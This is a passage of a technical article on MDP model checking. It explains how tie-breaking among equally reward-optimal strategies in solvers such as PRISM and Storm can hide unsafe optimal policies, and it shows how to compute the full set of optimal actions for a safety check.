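# Checking that every reward-optimal strategy of a Markov decision process satisfies a safety invariant

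## Decision processes, optimal strategies and safety invariants

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment partly subject to chance. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace the model to a maintenance problem that Richard Bellman posed in 1957. A machine produces good or defective items and sometimes breaks down, and its owner must decide when to inspect it, repair it or wait. MDPs have since spread from operations research to robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what to do from the rewards it receives.

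The usual aim in an MDP is to find a strategy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. An MDP often has many such strategies, which can differ in anything the reward leaves out, including whether the agent ever enters a state that its designers want it to avoid. Showing that one reward-optimal strategy is safe therefore does not show that the others are. Checking them all uses the optimisation theory of MDPs to identify the reward-optimal strategies, and probabilistic model checking to compute how likely an agent is to reach a given set of states.

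### The model and a running example

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a finite set of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

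A courier robot in a building can be in one of four states: start, corridor, laboratory and delivered. From the start it can go to the corridor, go to the laboratory or wait, and none of these actions earns an immediate reward. From either the corridor or the laboratory, its only action is to deliver the parcel, for a reward of 10. After delivery, the state no longer changes and the robot earns no further reward. Every move always succeeds. The building's safety rules forbid the robot to enter the laboratory, but the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

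### Strategies

A strategy is also called a policy, a scheduler or an adversary. In general, it maps the history of states visited and actions taken so far to a probability for each action currently available. A *memoryless* strategy depends only on the current state. A *deterministic* strategy puts all its probability on one action, while a *randomised* strategy may spread it over several. A strategy that is both memoryless and deterministic can be written as a table with one action per state.

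The courier has exactly three memoryless deterministic strategies, since it faces a choice only at the start. It has infinitely many other strategies, such as tossing a coin between the two routes, or waiting twice and then taking the corridor. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that memoryless deterministic strategies are also the easiest to implement. A history-dependent strategy requires a record of the past, and a randomised one chooses actions partly at random, which can be hard to explain when the actions are, say, medical treatments.

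Once a strategy is fixed, only chance determines how the process unfolds. Every event, such as "the courier enters the laboratory at some point", then has a definite probability, and every stream of rewards has a definite expected value.

### Discounted value and optimal actions

To compare strategies one needs a single number for a stream of rewards. The standard choice in reinforcement learning is the discounted sum. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives, and the value of a strategy from a state s is the expectation of

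r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and so on. (Model checkers usually work with undiscounted sums, which behave differently.) For the courier γ is 0.9. If it waits twice and then takes the corridor, the 10 arrives at the fourth step and counts for 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

An optimal strategy is one whose value no other strategy exceeds. Write V*(s) for the best value attainable from state s, and Q*(s, a) for the expected value of taking action a in s and playing optimally from then on. The two quantities define each other:

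Q*(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ]

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over the actions a available in s

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman optimality equation, one equation per state with V* as the unknown. It has exactly one solution. If two candidates for V* differ by at most d in any state, substituting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, because the candidates enter only through an average and a factor γ. If both candidates were solutions, the substitution would leave them unchanged, so the gap between them could not shrink and must be zero.

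The courier's optimal values can be computed backwards from delivery. No reward remains after delivery, so V* is 0 there. In the corridor and in the laboratory, V* is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. At the start, each of the two routes has Q* = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting returns the courier to the start one step later, so its Q* is 0.9 times V*(start). This is less than V*(start), so waiting cannot be optimal. Hence V*(start) = 9, and waiting has Q* = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

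An action is *optimal* in a state if its Q* equals the state's V*. A state with two or more optimal actions is a *tie*. The start is a tie because the corridor and the laboratory are both optimal. Grand-Clément proves that a finite discounted MDP always has a memoryless deterministic optimal strategy. He also proves that a memoryless strategy is optimal from every state if and only if it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. Ties allow many more optimal strategies, because any rule that picks among the optimal actions, whether by coin toss or based on the past, is also optimal. He therefore considers it improper to speak of "the" optimal policy. A courier that tosses a fair coin to choose between the corridor and the laboratory earns 9, the same as one that always takes the corridor.

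A strategy can also be optimal from the initial state without being optimal from every state, because mistakes in states the agent never visits do not lower its expected reward. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent first goes left or right, and on either side one action leads to a good final state and the other to a worthless one. A strategy that goes to one side and takes the good action there is optimal whatever it prescribes on the other side. But if one such strategy goes left, another goes right, and each prescribes the wrong action on the side it avoids, then mixing them with equal probability at every state leads to the worthless state half the time. The distinction matters little for safety, since an agent cannot enter a forbidden state along a path it never takes. At every state the agent reaches with positive probability, an optimal strategy must choose optimal actions,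 because a suboptimal action there would lower the expected discounted sum.

### Safety invariants and what a model checker computes

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of a run. The simplest way to state one is to list the states the agent must never enter. For the courier, the only forbidden state is the laboratory. A single visit there violates the invariant, whatever the courier does afterward.

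Model checkers, programs that test a formal model against a formal requirement, use "G a" to mean that a holds in every state of a run and "F a" to mean that a holds in at least one state. The manual of the model checker PRISM, *The P operator*, calls G "invariance" and F "reachability". A run satisfies "always outside the laboratory" exactly when it does not satisfy "eventually in the laboratory", so the probability that the invariant holds is one minus the probability of reaching the forbidden set.

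In an MDP, the probability of reaching a set of states depends on the strategy. A probabilistic model checker therefore reports the smallest and largest probabilities over all strategies, which PRISM users request with `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?`. Baier and colleagues give a recursion for the largest probability that is much like Bellman's but has no rewards or discounting. The probability is 1 in a target state, 0 in a state with no path to the target, and in any other state the largest expected value, over all actions, of that probability at the next state. Safety analysis uses the largest probability because it is the worst-case probability that something bad happens. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, counts this worst case among the field's essential queries.

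*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes two uses of these computations. *Verification* checks whether a property holds under all strategies, for example whether a robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8 however it chooses its moves. *Synthesis* looks for one strategy under which the property holds.

Neither verification nor synthesis, applied directly to the courier, addresses reward-optimal strategies. Verification of the invariant fails because some strategy leads the courier into the laboratory, and it would still fail if that route earned little reward and no optimal strategy took it. Synthesis succeeds, but it may return a strategy that keeps the courier waiting at the start forever, which is safe but earns no reward.

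### Some optimal strategy, or every optimal strategy

The question worth asking keeps the model checker's concern with all strategies but limits it to those that are optimal for the reward. Call a strategy safe if, from the initial state, it enters a forbidden state with probability 0. Two claims are then easy to confuse:

- *Some optimal strategy is safe*: at least one strategy attains V* from the initial state and is safe.
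- *Every optimal strategy is safe*: all strategies that attain V* from the initial state are safe.

The second implies the first, since an optimal strategy always exists. The converse fails wherever a tie has a safe side and an unsafe side. For the courier the first claim is true, thanks to the corridor, and the second is false, because of the laboratory. Small changes to the delivery rewards give all three possible outcomes:

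| Reward for delivery | V* at the start | Probability of entering the laboratory, all strategies | The same, optimal strategies only | Some optimal strategy safe? | Every optimal strategy safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from either place | 9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | no |
| 10 from the corridor, 5 from the laboratory | 9 | 0 to 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 5 from the corridor, 10 from the laboratory | 9 | 0 to 1 | 1 | no | no |

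Distinguishing the three cases requires finding the optimal actions, deleting all others from the MDP, and model-checking the restricted MDP, so that the check covers only strategies that use optimal actions. Neither the optimal value nor the ordinary model-checking result is enough to distinguish them.

The same question arises in several literatures, including the economics of contracts, where a principal pays an agent according to results and the agent may be indifferent between two actions. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) distinguishes "best" tie-breaking, in which the agent picks the action that is better for the principal, from "worst" tie-breaking, in which it picks the one that is worse. Earlier work had assumed the best case. The paper's result suggests that the choice hardly matters for robust contracts in general, but it does matter in the courier example, where the probability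 of entering the laboratory is 0 under best tie-breaking and 1 under worst. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also assumes that agents break ties in the principal's favour, and acknowledges that such a strong assumption is a problem in practice.

The stricter reading also appears in reinforcement learning. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, study how to replace a logical requirement with another objective, such as a reward, that a learner can maximise. They accept a replacement only if every strategy optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original requirement. If the requirement is a safety invariant that some strategy satisfies with certainty, this condition means that every strategy optimal for the new objective is safe. Their condition is more demanding than the stricter reading because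 it must hold for all possible transition probabilities, which the learner does not know in advance. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, also assume the worst case when several strategies are optimal, and extend the condition to deterministic strategies that are close to optimal.

The claim an engineer needs depends on who chooses the strategy. If the engineer computes the corridor strategy, installs it and allows no further changes, it is enough that one optimal strategy is safe. Often, though, a learning algorithm chooses the strategy, or a planner recomputes it whenever the map changes. Nobody then controls which of several equally good strategies results, so a test that last month's courier passed may not apply to this month's. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows two different strategies that Phased Q-learning produced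 on the same small grid. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note that separately trained strategies with similar returns can still behave differently and fail in different ways, which makes safety validation unreliable.

One response is to make training runs produce the same strategy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) argues that predictable behaviour requires identical strategies across runs, not just similar rewards. Its standard is that two runs with the same internal randomness but fresh data should, with high probability, end in the same strategy. Testing one run would then tell us about the other, but a learner could meet the standard by choosing the laboratory every time.

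The method of Hussing and colleagues pulls all training runs towards a common random strategy, more strongly where estimates of an action's value disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude. In the kind of strategy it aims for, an action's probability depends only on its value. The corridor and the laboratory have the same value, so they would get the same probability. Couriers from every training run would then follow the same strategy and enter the laboratory half the time.

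## Why one synthesized strategy says little about the others

A program that solves the courier's MDP normally returns a strategy that takes only one of the two tied routes, and the result of a safety check depends on which one. The choice usually depends on implementation details unrelated to safety, such as the order of a list or the computation's starting values.

### How value iteration arrives at a strategy

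Value iteration turns the Bellman equation into a repeated update. The program keeps an estimate of V* for every state, often starting at 0. In each sweep, it substitutes the current estimates for V* in the formula for Q* and takes the largest result in each state as that state's new estimate. Let Qₖ(s, a) be the value the formula gives with the estimates after k sweeps. The estimates approach V* for the same reason that the Bellman equation has only one solution. They may never reach it exactly, so the program stops once a sweep changes no estimate by more than a small threshold. After stopping, it reads off a strategy by choosing the action with the largest Qₖ in each state. According to Hartmanns and colleagues, variants of this method are the default in every model checker that entered QComp, a competition for such tools.

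For the courier, the first sweep raises the estimates for the corridor and the laboratory to 10. The start stays at 0 because all the states it leads to still had the estimate 0. The second sweep raises the start to 9, and the third changes nothing, so the program stops. The values are now exact, but to get a strategy from them, the program still has to pick between the two tied routes.

Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Dynamic Programming* of their book on reinforcement learning, define this step as taking the maximising action "with ties broken arbitrarily". They add that a randomised strategy may divide its probability among the tied actions in any way. One of their figures shows every maximising action in a 4 × 4 grid where each step has reward −1 and a run ends at either of two opposite corners. Of the 14 other cells, four have two optimal actions and two have four. There are therefore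 2⁴ × 4² = 256 optimal memoryless deterministic strategies, and a program that returns one action per cell returns only one of them.

### Ties settled by the order of the actions

A typical program finds the largest Qₖ by going through the list of actions and replacing the best one so far only when a later one has a strictly larger value. It therefore keeps the first of any actions tied for the largest value. If the list is "corridor, laboratory, wait", the courier takes the corridor and passes the safety check. If the list is "laboratory, corridor, wait", the courier takes the laboratory and fails. Both results would reverse if the program also replaced the action when the values were equal.

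The actions may be listed in the order an engineer typed them into the model, or a sorting routine may have ordered them. If the program sorts actions alphabetically, the corridor comes before the laboratory and the courier is safe. If a colleague then renames the corridor "passage", the laboratory comes first and the courier goes through it, although the building, the rewards and the safety rule have not changed.

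An engineer who suspects a tie of this kind can shuffle the list and solve the MDP again. This works only if the program treats the two values as equal, which it often does not.

### Ties settled by the speed of convergence

Suppose that instead of delivering anything from the laboratory, the courier stays there and earns 1 per step forever. The discounted value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the same as a delivery from the corridor. The choices at the start are still tied, so it is still not true that every optimal strategy is safe.

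Value iteration, however, estimates the corridor's value correctly after one sweep, because the corridor gives its whole reward in one step. The laboratory's estimate starts at 0 and includes one more step of reward with each sweep, so it is 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ) after k sweeps. Going to the laboratory from the start then has an estimated value of 9(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is below 9 for every finite k. The program therefore picks the corridor no matter when it stops or how it orders the actions.

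Value iteration can approach the true values from above as well as from below, as Hartmanns and colleagues explain. Suppose the table starts at 20 for every state except "delivered", which starts at its true value of 0. The corridor's estimate is again correct after one sweep, but the laboratory's estimate is now 9(1 + 0.9ᵏ), which is always more than 9.

| Sweeps (k) | Corridor | Laboratory, estimates starting at 0 | Laboratory, estimates starting at 20 |
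|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.86 | 12.14 |
| 50 | 9 | 8.954 | 9.046 |
| 100 | 9 | 8.99976 | 9.00024 |

After 100 sweeps the gap is about 0.00024 in either direction. With a stopping threshold of one millionth, the program that starts from 0 stops after 133 sweeps, with the laboratory still 0.0000074 behind. For the same MDP, one starting table therefore always gives a safe courier and the other always gives an unsafe one. This happens even in exact arithmetic, without rounding errors.

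Slow convergence can also hide an action that is strictly better. Hartmanns and colleagues test solvers on an MDP in which two chains of n states lead away from the initial state, one towards a target and the other towards a dead end. Moving takes the agent one step along its chain with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the beginning. Jumping takes it straight to the target or to the dead end, with probability 1/2 each. The best strategy moves almost everywhere and reaches the target with probability 2/3. But each sweep of value iteration carries the advantage of moving only one state further, and until then jumping looks best. With n = 20, standard value iteration in the model checkers Storm and mcsta gave 0.5 as the largest possible probability. Stopping that early can leave a user with a strategy that is not optimal. A missed tie is harder to notice, because the resulting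 value and strategy are both correct.

### Policy iteration keeps the action it has

Policy iteration works on strategies directly. It starts from a memoryless deterministic strategy, computes that strategy's value in every state, switches to actions that would do better given those values, and repeats. In the version Sutton and Barto set out, the program picks a maximising action afresh in every round and stops when no state's action has changed. If it broke ties arbitrarily, it could switch the courier from the corridor to the laboratory and back forever. A common rule prevents this by changing an action only when another is strictly better.

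Under that rule, the initial strategy determines which of the tied routes the program returns. If the initial strategy takes the corridor, the program computes that the start is worth 9 and that switching to the laboratory would also give 9. Since that is no improvement, it stops and returns the corridor. If the initial strategy takes the laboratory, the program returns the laboratory for the same reason. If the initial strategy is to wait forever, which is worth 0, both routes are strict improvements and the program chooses between them by the order of the actions.

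The initial strategy is often arbitrary. Hartmanns and colleagues also describe a "warm start", in which the program first runs some value iteration and then begins policy iteration with the actions that look best. This saves time, because policy iteration stops after a single round if its initial strategy is already optimal. In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step, a warm start from estimates of 0 chooses the corridor, and policy iteration keeps that choice. The values it reports are exact, but the choice between equally good actions still depends on how fast their estimates converged. Linear programming, the other standard method, computes only the values of the states, so a program that uses it must also pick a maximising action afterwards.

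### What PRISM and Storm export

A solver has the value of every action when it picks one, so it could list all the tied actions. The two best-known probabilistic model checkers do not list them when they export a strategy.

*Strategies*, a page of PRISM's current manual, describes the switch `-exportstrat`, which saves an optimal strategy along with the result of a query. The simplest format lists one action for each state, such as "east" for the cell (0,0). PRISM can also export the model that results from following the strategy, in either of two modes. The default, "reduce", removes the choices that the strategy has settled, which turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a process with only random transitions. A user can load this chain back into PRISM and analyse it further. The other mode, "restrict", keeps the form of the original model but limits its choices, giving, in the manual's example,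 "an MDP with just one choice in each state".

The second mode is named "restrict", so a user could easily mistake its export for the restricted MDP, which keeps every optimal action. For the courier, the export would contain either the corridor or the laboratory, but not both. In most such exports, PRISM also omits by default any state that the strategy never reaches. If the strategy takes the corridor, the exported model may not contain the laboratory, and a check that the courier never enters it is bound to succeed.

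For some queries, such as reaching a goal within a given number of steps, PRISM produces finite-memory strategies. These can choose different actions on two visits to the same state because the query requires it, not because they list alternatives.

Storm behaves the same way. *Working with Schedulers*, a guide to Storm's Python interface, demonstrates the export on a coin-tossing protocol with two processes, minimizing the probability that the protocol finishes with both coins showing 1. Storm returns a "fully defined memoryless deterministic scheduler", a table with one numbered choice for each of the model's 272 states. The choice is 0 in 243 of them. The table doesn't show whether choice 0 was the only action available in a given state, the only optimal one, or the first of several equally good ones.

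Neither export is faulty, since one action per state is enough to attain the optimum. But a user who wants to know about the other optimal strategies has to consult the values.

### How far apart optimal strategies can be

The courier example was built to have a tie. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Storm that shows how much equally optimal strategies can differ in models that were not built around one. The experiment uses Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, in which a robot crosses a grid of slippery ice to reach a target. If the robot falls into a hole, it can no longer move. The aim is to maximize the probability of reaching the target, regardless of the number of steps.

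Busatto-Gaston and colleagues generated 100 layouts of 10 × 10 cells. They put walls around the border, made each inner cell a wall with probability 0.1, and then made each remaining cell a hole with the same probability. They chose the start and the target at random from the cells that were left. On open ice, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 10/12 and otherwise slips to either side.

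For each layout they computed two strategies that maximise the probability of reaching the target. The first was the one Storm returned for that objective. The second had the smallest expected number of steps among all such strategies, counting only runs that reach the target. To find it, they first removed the actions that lower the probability, a step that needs a more careful theorem than it does in the discounted case.

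They ranked the layouts by the ratio between the two step counts and published one from each tenth of the ranking. Six of those ten are shown here:

| Probability of reaching the target, both strategies | Expected steps, shortest optimal strategy | Expected steps, Storm's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 76.48 | 76.48 |
| 0.52 | 299.75 | 629.16 |
| 1.00 | 3.44 | 34.47 |
| 0.68 | 264.04 | 9,598.81 |
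| 1.00 | 3.66 | 5,711.76 |
| 0.91 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 |

Storm's strategy took at least twice as many steps as necessary in nine out of ten layouts, ten times as many in 69%, and a thousand times as many in 23%.

In one layout, the shortest optimal strategy takes about 34 steps on average and Storm's takes about 345, because Storm's strategy keeps the robot circling in an area of 6 × 3 cells on the left of the grid until it happens to slip out. Where there are no holes nearby, circling doesn't change the probability that the robot eventually reaches the target. Many moves are therefore tied, and Storm has to return one of them for each cell. If a safety rule closed one cell of that area to robots, Storm's strategy could easily break the rule while a more direct, equally optimal strategy kept it.

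The size of these differences partly reflects the experiment's design, which compares Storm's strategy with the shortest optimal one. A typical optimal strategy may lie anywhere between the two. A discounted reward for reaching the target would favour early arrival and so remove many of these ties, but it would leave others, such as those between two routes of the same length and risk. The experiment also measured steps, not violations of a safety invariant. Still, it shows that a solver's strategy can be extreme in a respect that the objective ignores, and that this happens often in randomly drawn grids.

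### Why checking more strategies is a weak remedy

Because checking one optimal strategy reveals little about the others, an engineer might generate many and check each one. This works when violations are common. The courier in the original example has two memoryless deterministic optimal strategies, one of them unsafe, so ten random picks would all miss the unsafe one with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

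It works badly when a violation needs several choices together. Imagine a larger building with a row of twenty junctions. At each junction the courier can go on to the next one or turn off along a side passage to the delivery point. Beyond the last junction, the way on leads through the laboratory. All routes take the same number of steps and earn the same reward, so every junction is a tie. Twenty two-way ties give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic strategies, all optimal, and only the one that goes straight on at every junction enters the laboratory. The probability that 1,000 strategies drawn at random include it is

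1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00095

or about 0.1%. An even chance of finding it takes about 727,000 draws, and one more junction doubles that number. Simulating a single courier that tosses a fair coin at each junction is no better, because it would enter the laboratory in one run out of 1,048,576 on average. Yet the building has only 40 tied actions, and a search that follows all of them finds the laboratory almost immediately.

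The calculation also overstates how well sampling works, because it assumes that every optimal strategy is equally likely to turn up. A solver without random elements returns the same strategy each time it runs on the same input, and reversing the order of all the actions at once gives at most one more. A second model checker may not find a new strategy either, since it probably also uses value iteration and may start from the same estimates. In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step, value iteration from estimates of 0 never selects the laboratory, however often the engineer shuffles the list of actions.

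### Networks that copy one solver's choices

Training neural networks with different random seeds is no better a source of variety if they all learn from the same solved strategy. This happens in *behavioural cloning*, where a network learns to imitate recorded decisions. The courier's training data would label the start state with one action, say the corridor. Training would then penalise any probability the network gives to the laboratory, just as if the laboratory were a bad choice. A hundred such networks would probably all take the corridor, so a hundred passed safety checks would provide no more evidence about the laboratory than one.

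Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, ran an experiment of this form for a different purpose, to find out whether the Rashomon effect also occurs in strategies. In statistics, the Rashomon effect is that several models can make the same predictions while relying on different features of the data. Their MDP describes a taxi that carries passengers across a grid without running out of fuel. They used Storm to compute an optimal strategy for completing five jobs, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 networks on these records, each from a different random seed.

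They then built the exact Markov chain that each network produces in the taxi model and compared the chains. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and completed the five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 fell into nine further groups, none of which was certain to complete the jobs. The differences in behaviour therefore came from errors rather than from different optimal strategies.

Other optimal strategies very probably exist. Gross and colleagues remark that different optimal strategies for one objective typically visit different states or take different actions, and a taxi on a grid can often choose between routes that use the same amount of fuel. However, they did not count the ties in their model, so the experiment does not show how many alternatives the networks missed. It also covers only one environment and one expert strategy. Still, the result is what one would expect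 if the networks learned Storm's tie-breaks along with the rest of its strategy.

Internally, the 82 networks ranked the inputs differently, with some giving more weight to fuel and others to the taxi's position, and these differences affected their behaviour when the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five networks that behaved identically on five jobs and tested them on more. Their probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94 with seven jobs, and all five were 0 with nine. Even copies of the same strategy that behave identically in one model can therefore behave differently in a slightly different one.

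Gross and colleagues also combined the five networks into a rule that allows any action at least one of them would choose. The resulting MDP had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the original, and still contained a strategy that completed up to ten jobs with certainty. However, the combined rule may omit some optimal actions. For the original five jobs, it adds no alternatives because the five networks choose the same action in every state they reach. If Storm had sent the taxi along one of two equally good streets, the combined rule would not allow the other.

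## Computing every optimal action

Comparing V* with the Q* of each action in a solved MDP gives every optimal action, including ties that an exported strategy does not show. When rewards are discounted, the complete list of these actions describes every optimal strategy, including those that use memory or randomization. All numbers below are exact, and γ is greater than 0, because with γ = 0 only the first step would count.

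### Adding up the losses along a run

The *loss* of action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the expected reward that an agent gives up by taking a once and playing optimally afterwards. A loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action is optimal. At the courier's start, the corridor and the laboratory each have a loss of 0, and waiting has a loss of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9.

The central theorem is that a strategy is optimal from the start state if and only if, after every history it can produce, it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. This holds for all strategies, not just the memoryless ones covered by Grand-Clément's result about optimal actions.

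The proof adds up the losses along a run. Let sₜ, aₜ and rₜ be the state, action and reward at step t, and let lossₜ be the loss of aₜ in sₜ. By definition, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward of the step plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. This holds whatever the strategy remembers, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Writing Q* as V* minus the loss and rearranging gives

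E[rₜ] = E[V*(sₜ)] − γ E[V*(sₜ₊₁)] − E[lossₜ]

where E is the expectation under the strategy. Now multiply each such equation by γᵗ and add up the first n of them. The term −γ E[V*(s₁)] from step 0 cancels the term +γ E[V*(s₁)] from step 1, and so on down the line, which leaves

E[r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ₋₁] = V*(s₀) − γⁿ E[V*(sₙ)] − E[loss₀ + γ loss₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ lossₙ₋₁]

A finite MDP has a largest and a smallest V*, so the remainder γⁿ E[V*(sₙ)] shrinks to zero as n grows. Hence

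value of the strategy = V*(s₀) − E[loss₀ + γ loss₁ + γ² loss₂ + …]

If the strategy takes only optimal actions, every loss is zero and its value is V*(s₀), so it is optimal. Suppose instead that some history of t steps has probability p > 0, and that the strategy then takes an action of loss d > 0 with probability q > 0. Its value falls short of V*(s₀) by at least γᵗ × p × q × d. Later actions cannot make up the shortfall, because no loss is negative, so the strategy is not optimal.

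The courier that waits twice and then takes the corridor loses 0.9 at the first step and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the second. Its value is 9 − 1.71 = 7.29, which matches the value computed directly from its rewards. A courier that waits forever loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, leaving a value of 0.

Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, prove the same identity for processes that end after a fixed number of steps, which leave no remainder. An endless process needs a separate condition on the remainder. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) call a strategy "thrifty" if it takes only actions that conserve V*, and "equalizing" if the remainder tends to zero. For non-negative discounted rewards, they prove that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is both. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations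 of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, state that this pair of conditions characterises optimal plans "in great generality". In a finite discounted MDP every strategy is equalizing, so only thriftiness needs checking, but without discounting a thrifty strategy can be suboptimal.

### Optimal from the start, or from every state

The theorem restricts a strategy only at the histories it can produce, so a strategy that is optimal from the initial state may still prescribe bad actions in states it never visits. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent goes left or right, and following one such strategy in some states and another in the rest can lead it to a worthless final state.

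Strategies that are optimal from every state do not have this problem. Each state has its own set of optimal actions, and any choice from one set goes with any choice from the others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, express this product form as a proposition. A set of memoryless strategies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if one can assign each state a non-empty set of actions, such that the optimal strategies are exactly those that choose from the assigned sets. (Whether a reward exists for a given assignment is a question about designing rewards.)

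Skalse and Abate define an optimal strategy as one that maximises expected reward from the initial distribution over states. Under that definition, Grand-Clément's left-or-right example is a counterexample to the proposition, since its optimal set is not closed under recombination. The proposition is correct if "optimal" means optimal from every state. It is also correct if the initial distribution gives every state some probability, because a suboptimal action in any state would then lower the expected reward.

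*Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves a similar result for average reward per step. If every memoryless deterministic strategy can get from any state to any other, then any state-by-state combination of optimal strategies is optimal, and so is any strategy that switches among them from one visit to the next. Every state in such a process is visited, so a memoryless strategy that chooses a bad action in any state is not optimal.

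The safety check can use the state-by-state sets of optimal actions without missing any run of a strategy that is optimal from the start. If such a strategy prescribes suboptimal actions at histories it cannot produce, replacing them with optimal ones makes it optimal from every state and leaves its runs unchanged.

### The largest multi-strategy that stays optimal

A rule that permits several actions in a state leaves a choice open, so it is not an ordinary strategy. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) calls it a *multi-strategy*. In its simplest form, a multi-strategy assigns each state a non-empty set of allowed actions. A strategy *complies* with it if it takes only allowed actions, and the multi-strategy is *sound* for a requirement if every compliant strategy meets that requirement.

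Dräger and colleagues also let a multi-strategy choose the set of allowed actions at random. In one of their examples, a robot may go east or south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3 and only east with probability 0.2. A compliant robot can then go east with any overall probability from 0.2 to 0.7. Optimal actions don't require this randomization, because one fixed set per state describes them. Dräger and colleagues consider memoryless strategies, but here a compliant strategy may also use memory to choose among the allowed actions.

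Let Opt(s) be the set of optimal actions in state s. By the theorem, every strategy that complies with Opt is optimal from every state. If a multi-strategy allows a non-optimal action in some state, a compliant strategy can take that action immediately when it starts there, so it is not optimal from that state. Any multi-strategy whose compliant strategies are all optimal from every state can therefore allow only actions in Opt. So Opt is the unique *maximally permissive optimal scheduler*, the multi-strategy that permits as many actions as possible while every compliant strategy stays optimal.

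Uniqueness depends on requiring optimality from every state. If only the value from the start mattered, a multi-strategy could forbid the courier to enter the laboratory and then allow a hundred useless actions inside it. It would permit more actions than Opt but no new behaviour. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz avoid this in *Permissive strategies* by comparing the runs that two multi-strategies allow instead of the actions. By that comparison, Opt is also the largest multi-strategy that keeps the courier optimal from the start.

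A largest rule does not always exist. Bernet and colleagues show that, in two-player games on graphs, a winning strategy that allows all the behaviour of every other winning strategy exists only when the game is essentially about avoiding a set of bad positions. Discounted optimality has this form because a strategy fails exactly when it takes a non-optimal action, which happens at a definite step. The goal "deliver the parcel eventually" does not have this form. A courier can wait any finite number of times and still succeed, so any limit on waiting rules out some successful behaviour, but a rule with no limit also allows the courier to wait forever.

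Opt is also compact. The number of memoryless deterministic strategies that comply with a multi-strategy is the product of the sizes of its sets, as Song and Marrero (2026) note in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, which uses multi-strategies to offer doctors a choice of treatments. In Sutton and Barto's grid, Opt lists 24 actions, which represent all 256 optimal strategies. Opt is easy to compute because it allows no loss. Song and Marrero prove that when some loss is allowed and actions have different weights, finding the acceptable list with the greatest total weight is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

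### From values to sets of actions

The theorem turns the search for all optimal strategies into a short calculation:

1. Compute V*(s) for every state s.
2. For every state s and every action a available there, compute Q*(s, a) from V*.
3. Put a in Opt(s) if Q*(s, a) = V*(s), and leave it out otherwise.

Steps 2 and 3 use each transition once, so together they take about as much computation as one sweep of value iteration. The equality test is unreliable with approximate values, but if the probabilities, rewards and γ are rational, then V* and Q* are too, and a program can test the equality exactly using rational arithmetic.

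Opt can also be checked by computing the worst value that a compliant strategy can have. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, find this value by deleting the actions that are not allowed, reversing the sign of every reward, and solving the resulting MDP. The optimal value of that MDP is the worst compliant value with its sign reversed. Song and Marrero add that memory and randomness cannot make the worst value any lower. If Opt is correct, the worst value equals V* in every state. A smaller value means that Opt contains a non-optimal action, but the check cannot detect a missing tied action, because removing an optimal action never lowers the worst value.

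Step 1 remains. Value iteration usually only approaches V*, but linear programming and policy iteration can compute it exactly, as can backward induction for processes with a deadline.

### Ties in the linear program

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. The program for V* has one unknown V(s) per state and one constraint per action:

minimise the sum over s of w(s) × V(s)

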